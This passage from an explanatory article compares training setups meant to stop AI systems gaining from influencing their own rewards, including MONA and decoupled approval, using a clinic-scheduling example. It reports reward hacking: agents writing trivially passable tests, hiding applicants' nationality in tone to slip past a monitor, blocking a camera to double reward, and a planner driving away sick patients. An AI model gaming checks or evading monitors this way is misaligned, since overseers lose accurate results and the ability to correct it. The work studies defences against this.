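In the simulated news site, context swapping did not noticeably change the speed or extent of the drift under PBT. Without PBT, it mainly made the recommenders learn less well. There were 20 copies and the interval was 10 steps, so the number of copies was not the problem.

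Krueger and colleagues think swapping doesn't suit this environment because its copies diverge. Once one site has mostly sports fans and another mostly readers of political news, the best recommendations differ, and a recommender that moves between them has to keep relearning its task. This explains the poorer learning better than it explains the persistent drift. Part of the drift may never have come from a learned incentive, and swapping wouldn't remove that part.

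Lasting changes may be another reason. The effect of a move in the dilemma disappears after one step, but a change in a reader's interests on the news site can outlast a full rotation. When a recommender returns after 20 steps, some of the changes it caused may remain. Requiring N to exceed T prevents it from returning within the current interval, but not in later ones. A designer would also want a full rotation to take longer than the effects last.

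Krueger and colleagues also assume that the copies don't influence each other. Simulations can guarantee this, but clinics in the same city share patients, staff and a reputation. If a plan changes habits across the whole city, the planner will encounter the effects at every clinic it moves to. The other planners benefit too, so the plan may still not rank higher in a side-by-side comparison. But a company that compares this year's results with last year's will see an improvement and may keep whatever it changed.

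Swapping has no effect if one model serves every site, because each copy is replaced by an identical one. In the formulas above, *q* is then either 0 or 1. If a company replaces H with S everywhere, its average rises from 80 to 85, whether or not it rotates the copies. This is a serious limitation, since developers commonly deploy one model to many customers.

### Crediting each plan with its own results only

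A simpler setup trains with a policy-gradient method, treats each plan as a separate episode and has no outer loop that selects on outcomes. The evidence for it is good, but it comes only from the very small learners that passed the unit tests. Rewards that result from earlier actions cancel out of the average update regardless of who took those actions, so the setup works in a shared world and when one model is used at every site.

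The clinic gives up preventive care and its 5 points a month. The company also has to choose learning rates and model versions without looking at which planner's clinics did best. That may be harder to accept, because comparing live results is the obvious way to find out whether a product works.

The protection is also easy to lose by accident. If a team trains ten planners correctly and then keeps the one that performed best over a year, it has added an outer loop, even if nobody changed the training code.

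### Selecting on situations that no planner can change

Developers can compare planners on a fixed set of situations. For the clinic, they might collect 200 patient lists before deploying any planner and score every candidate on those lists. If a share *r* of the lists comes from months after S, H scores 80 + 10*r* and S scores 75 + 10*r*. Context swapping gives formulas of the same form, because both methods stop planners from inheriting better situations than their rivals. A fixed set requires no rotation, so it also works when one model serves every clinic.

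No one appears to have run the unit tests with this kind of outer loop. Experimenters could easily add it to the dilemma by tossing a coin before each ranking to set the previous move for every agent. Defecting would then earn 1/2 more than cooperating on average, and PBT should spread defection instead of cooperation.

A fixed set of patient lists becomes outdated as patients and treatments change. Developers could replace it with recent lists, the same for every candidate, but a planner might have changed those lists in its own favor. For example, it might have driven away a group of patients that it schedules badly and the other candidates schedule well, so it would do better than they do on the new lists. Lists from clinics that no candidate has served would avoid this problem.

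Plans are also harder to score from recorded data than predictions are. A recorded click can serve as the right answer for any recommender that tries to predict it, but a month of clinic records shows only what happened under the schedule the clinic used. To score a different schedule, the developers need a simulator or a judge.

*MONA* points out that a planner whose outcomes are simulated has no incentive to exploit features of the real world that the simulator leaves out. For example, a simulator that covers one month of appointments and ignores whether patients return would give S no credit for driving them away.

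### Training on outputs that nobody uses

Stuart Armstrong's counterfactual oracle, discussed in Dai's 2019 forum post, goes further and prevents an output from influencing its own score. People see and use most of the system's answers, but a small, randomly chosen share are hidden from everyone. Training uses only the hidden answers, comparing each with what later happened.

Hiding a system's predictions prevents them from being self-fulfilling. Krueger and colleagues cite an example from Armstrong and O'Rorke in which a system raises the price of an asset by publicly predicting the rise. A hidden prediction can't affect the price, so the system can only score well by predicting what would happen anyway.

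The method yields little training data. If the designers hide one answer in 50, a thousand questions yield 20 training examples, and people have to manage without an answer those 20 times. The answers that people do see can also still change the world in ways that make later hidden questions easier. Gradient descent on the hidden answers doesn't reward this, but an outer loop that keeps the most accurate model after a year would.

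The main problem with hiding a planner's schedule is that nobody carries it out, so it has no outcome to learn from. The staff write their own schedule instead, and the month's score measures only how well that one worked. The planner could learn to imitate the staff, but not to outperform them.

A company could instead train a system to predict the score of a schedule that somebody else proposes. The clinic would carry out the schedule, giving the system outcomes to learn from, but would keep the prediction hidden. The company could then use the system to evaluate a planner's proposals in advance. Whether S looks attractive would depend on how many months the predicted score covers.

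### Rating one plan and carrying out another

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) addresses a related problem, in which a system's actions influence the feedback it learns from. Its example is a personal assistant that learns from its user's ratings and may learn to turn the user into someone who gives high ratings.

Their agent draws two actions from the same policy at each step. It carries out one and asks a supervisor to rate the other, and the update uses only the rated action, *k*:

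θ ← θ + α · (rating of *k*) · ∇ log π(*k* | *s*)

The supervisor rates the action's long-term merit, so the algorithm needs no discounted future reward and can set γ to 0.

Suppose an agent can either do useful work, which the supervisor rates 1, or press a button, which the supervisor rates 0. Pressing the button adds 10 to the next rating. The agent currently chooses each action half the time. Positive numbers in the last column make the agent more likely to press the button.

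| Action carried out | Action rated | Rating received | Rating × score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | Work | 1 | −0.5 |
| Work | Button | 0 | 0 |
| Button | Work | 11 | −5.5 |
| Button | Button | 10 | 5 |

The average is −0.25, so the agent learns to work. An ordinary algorithm always rates the action the agent carried out, so only the first and last rows apply. Their average is 2.25, so that agent learns to press the button. With separate draws, the extra 10 points are as likely to reinforce working as pressing the button, and they cancel for the same reason that inherited rewards cancel in the dilemma.

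Uesato and colleagues prove the general result assuming that tampering shifts all ratings by the same amount. If pressing the button raised only the rating for pressing it, the third row would contribute −0.5 instead of −5.5. The average would be 1, and the agent would learn to press the button. They acknowledge that many realistic kinds of tampering don't meet this assumption. For example, a plan might persuade a manager to like plans of its own type.

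In REALab, a simulated 3D environment for studying tampering, neural networks trained with standard algorithms learned to tamper, while those trained with decoupled approval avoided it and still performed well on the task. A version based on Q-learning could settle on tampering without an extra correction, because the algorithm updates its estimates more often for the actions it requests feedback on more often.

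Each month, the clinic's planner would write two schedules, one for the staff to carry out and one for the manager to rate. The clinic could use its schedule before the manager did any rating, unlike in a setup where a person reviews every action first. But the manager's ratings would have to be accurate without any result to check them against. Uesato and colleagues assume the user knows the environment well enough to do this.

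Decoupled approval protects the updates but does not protect the choice between planners. A planner that has driven away the difficult patients will get easier lists, and the manager may well rate its schedules more highly. If the company keeps the planner with the highest average rating, it can again favor planners that change their patient lists.

### MONA

MONA, which stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, comes from a team at Google DeepMind. It trains an agent one step at a time and adds an overseer's estimate of the step's future value to the reward. At each step, the agent learns to maximize

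immediate reward + approval

In MONA, the approval can take the distant future into account, but it must not depend on what actually happens after the action. The researchers cut each sequence of actions into single-step episodes, add the approval to each reward and run an ordinary policy-gradient algorithm. MONA therefore resembles per-plan training with an extra reward term for foresight.

According to a theorem in *MONA*, an ordinary RL agent has an incentive to control all later states and rewards, while a MONA agent has an incentive to control only the immediate result of its action, the immediate reward, and the overseer's approval. The MONA agent can still gain by misleading the overseer about the current step, but not by acting now to make later rewards easier to get.

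#### Easy tests and hidden nationality

The researchers compared MONA with ordinary RL in three environments and gave both the same rewards. In the first, Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model, wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another copy of the model judged whether the tests were valid and correct. Good tests earned up to 0.1, and passing them earned up to 1. Giving up half of the 0.1 for tests would therefore increase the total reward if doing so raised the share of tests passed by more than 5 percentage points.

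Agents trained with ordinary RL learned to write tests that were easy to pass. After about 500 training steps, one was asked to write a program that sorts a list. It wrote the same test ten times, using a list that was already sorted, and then wrote a program that returned the list unchanged. Agents trained with MONA scored lower than the ordinary RL agents on the tests they wrote themselves, but higher on separate, high-quality tests. Each method was run ten times, with qualitatively similar results.

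Part of this success may be due to the judging model. In an interview, the podcast host Daniel Filan asked David Lindner, one of the researchers, why MONA's agents didn't also write trivial tests, since these are correct too. Lindner thought that the judging model probably scored thorough tests slightly higher, although its instructions mentioned only validity and correctness. The team hadn't tried a reward for correctness alone. MONA removes the later benefit of a bad first step, but something still has to favor the good first step at least slightly.

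The second environment involved 5,000-dollar loans. The model summarized an application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, and then accepted or rejected it after seeing only the summary. The researchers had constructed the data so that an applicant's cash flow gave the right answer 70 per cent of the time and nationality gave it every time. A right decision earned 1 and a wrong one lost 1, so the best possible average without nationality was

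0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4

MONA reached roughly this level. Ordinary RL exceeded it, although a monitor found almost no references to nationality in either method's summaries. The ordinary RL agent had learned to describe English applicants, whom the data marked for rejection, more negatively than Welsh ones. When the researchers changed only the nationality in each application, ordinary RL's performance fell sharply and MONA's didn't change. Because this test changed nationality directly, it is strong evidence that MONA blocked cooperation between the two steps.

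A fourth environment, in which two agents bid in a series of auctions, gave no useful comparison. The researchers expected ordinary RL to teach the agents to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents tried this but didn't keep it up, so MONA had no lasting multi-step strategy to prevent.

#### Camera Dropbox and a follow-up from 2026

The remaining environment, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid on which an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in, so an agent that first blocks the camera can push in two boxes and collect twice the reward. Agents trained over long horizons learned to do this, but agents trained with MONA didn't. Retraining with MONA also corrected an agent that had already learned to always block the camera, so MONA can remove the behavior as well as prevent it.

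Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, tested approval from a learned model. The original experiment computed approval exactly from a policy that already behaved as intended, which no real overseer could do. Heath used two simple classifiers, one to predict intended behaviour and one to predict blocking the camera, and took the difference between their outputs as the approval.

| Behaviour | Ordinary RL | MONA, exact approval | MONA, learned approval |
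|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks the camera and scores twice | 91.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Pushes in one box as intended | 7.7% | 99.9% | 11.9% |

The first two columns use data that the original team released, so they aren't an independent replication. The last column shows the best of Heath's own runs with a learned approval model. That run had 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and he ran most of his settings only once.

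The zero in the last column is weak evidence of safety because, as Heath points out, an agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to cheat. With more training, it might learn the task or learn to block the camera. The result shows that good approval is hard to supply, even in a world of 16 squares.

#### What MONA gives up

Agents trained with MONA can't learn a brilliant strategy if the overseer sees no merit in it. *MONA* gives the example of move 37 in the second game between AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, and the champion Lee Sedol. Experts first took the move for a mistake and later judged it brilliant. Filan doubts this example supports the point, because Lee and the commentators took the move seriously once they saw it. To measure the lost performance directly, he suggests training a Go program with a good amateur's judgement as its approval signal and seeing how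 far it surpasses that amateur.

In theory, an agent trained with MONA can somewhat outperform its overseer. The researchers prove that if the approval equals the future reward an expert would collect, an agent that fully optimizes MONA's objective does at least as well as the expert. It can choose better steps than the expert would, as long as the expert can recognize their value. Still, the team advised against using MONA for the systems of early 2025, because developers could usually detect and correct reward hacking in those systems.

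Step size also matters because MONA doesn't prevent cheating within a step. The researchers therefore recommend steps too small to do unacceptable harm. A monthly schedule is quite a large step, and a national infrastructure plan would be a much larger one.

### When the evaluator can see the future

Advance evaluation can distinguish preventive care (P) from driving patients away (S) because a manager can read the plans, which methods based only on scores don't allow. Suppose the clinic used H last month, and the manager expects preventive care to be worth 10 points later but gives S no credit for patients who leave.

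| Plan | This month's score | Manager's approval | Total | Total if approval is next month's forecast gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H | 80 | 0 | 80 | 80 |
| S | 75 | 0 | 75 | 85 |
| P | 75 | 10 | 85 | 85 |

When trained on the manager's approval, the planner learns preventive care. If the company replaces the manager with an accurate forecast of next month's score, S beats H and ties with P. The forecast brings the long-run effect back into training, even though nobody waits for a real outcome.

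*MONA* shows a similar failure in the loan environment. The researchers gave each summary to a fixed copy of the model and used its loan decision as the approval. The agent soon learned to convey nationality through its tone, and the fixed copy responded to it. Updating on one step at a time didn't help, because the approval already included the result of the next step.

The researchers describe a range of ways to produce approval, roughly from the safest to the least safe. Applied to the clinic, they differ in how easily the benefit of S gets in:

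| Source of the approval | When S gets credit for driving patients away |
|---|---|
| The manager imagines completing the work personally | If the manager would use the absence of those patients |
| The manager judges the plan's value, assuming the planner continues | If the manager foresees the gain and overlooks or accepts its cause |
| A stronger predictor, such as a prediction market, judges it | If the predictor forecasts the score and ignores how it arises |
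| The manager continues from the plan in a simulator or in reality | If the trial includes patients leaving |
| The planner continues from the plan in a simulator | If the simulator includes patients leaving |
| The company waits for the real outcome | Always, as in ordinary RL |

Most of MONA's main experiments used approval of the second kind. Filan and Lindner discussed when it fails. An evaluator will reward S only if they foresee the gain but don't understand that it comes from driving away the sick. Lindner thinks this seldom happens when people imagine a plan's consequences, but he agrees that it could happen with prediction markets. It seems quite ordinary for a clinic, since a statistical model trained on past schedules and scores would predict the gain from the start without identifying its cause.

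Filan put to Lindner a related objection from Richard Ngo, who has criticized myopic training. A system writing a book might begin with a paragraph that leads towards propaganda, and a reader who imagines the finished book and expects to like it would approve of that paragraph. Lindner accepted that such a policy could score well under MONA, but he thought training was unlikely to find it, because the first steps of such strategies usually look odd to people. His answer is reasonable for strange behaviour such as blocking a camera, but it is less reassuring for slightly shorter appointments, which look normal.

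The evaluator's independence matters as much as its foresight. If a company selects evaluators by the later scores of the clinics they advise, it favours evaluators that approve of S. The outer loop then acts on the evaluator instead of the planner, with much the same result.

### Comparing the setups

For a company with one planner in many clinics, a sensible combination would be to credit each plan only with its own month's results, add a manager's approval for investments such as preventive care, and compare versions on patient lists from clinics that none of them has served. None of the experiments described here tested this combination. The manager would need to examine how a plan achieves its gains, and the company would have to avoid choosing versions by their annual results.

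| Setup | What it blocks | What it costs | Does it work in one shared world? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context swapping | Selection for benefits that a learner leaves behind in its own copy | Many similar, separate sites; poorer learning when they diverge | No |
| Policy gradient for each plan, with no selection on outcomes | Credit for making later situations easier | Good long-term investments; choosing versions by live results | Yes, while nobody selects on live results |
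| Selection on fixed situations | Advantages from inheriting easier situations | Regular new data from elsewhere; a simulator or judge to score plans | Yes, if scores exclude later periods |
| Counterfactual oracle | An answer's influence on its own score | Most of the training data; some answers that nobody can use | For predictions, without selection on long-run accuracy; not for plans |
| Decoupled approval | A carried-out plan's influence on its own rating | Accurate ratings of plans that nobody has tried | Yes, if tampering shifts all ratings equally and nobody selects on average ratings |
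| MONA | Credit for later results, except through the overseer's foresight | Strategies whose value the overseer can't see | Yes, if approval is independent of outcomes and the overseer recognizes harmful gains |
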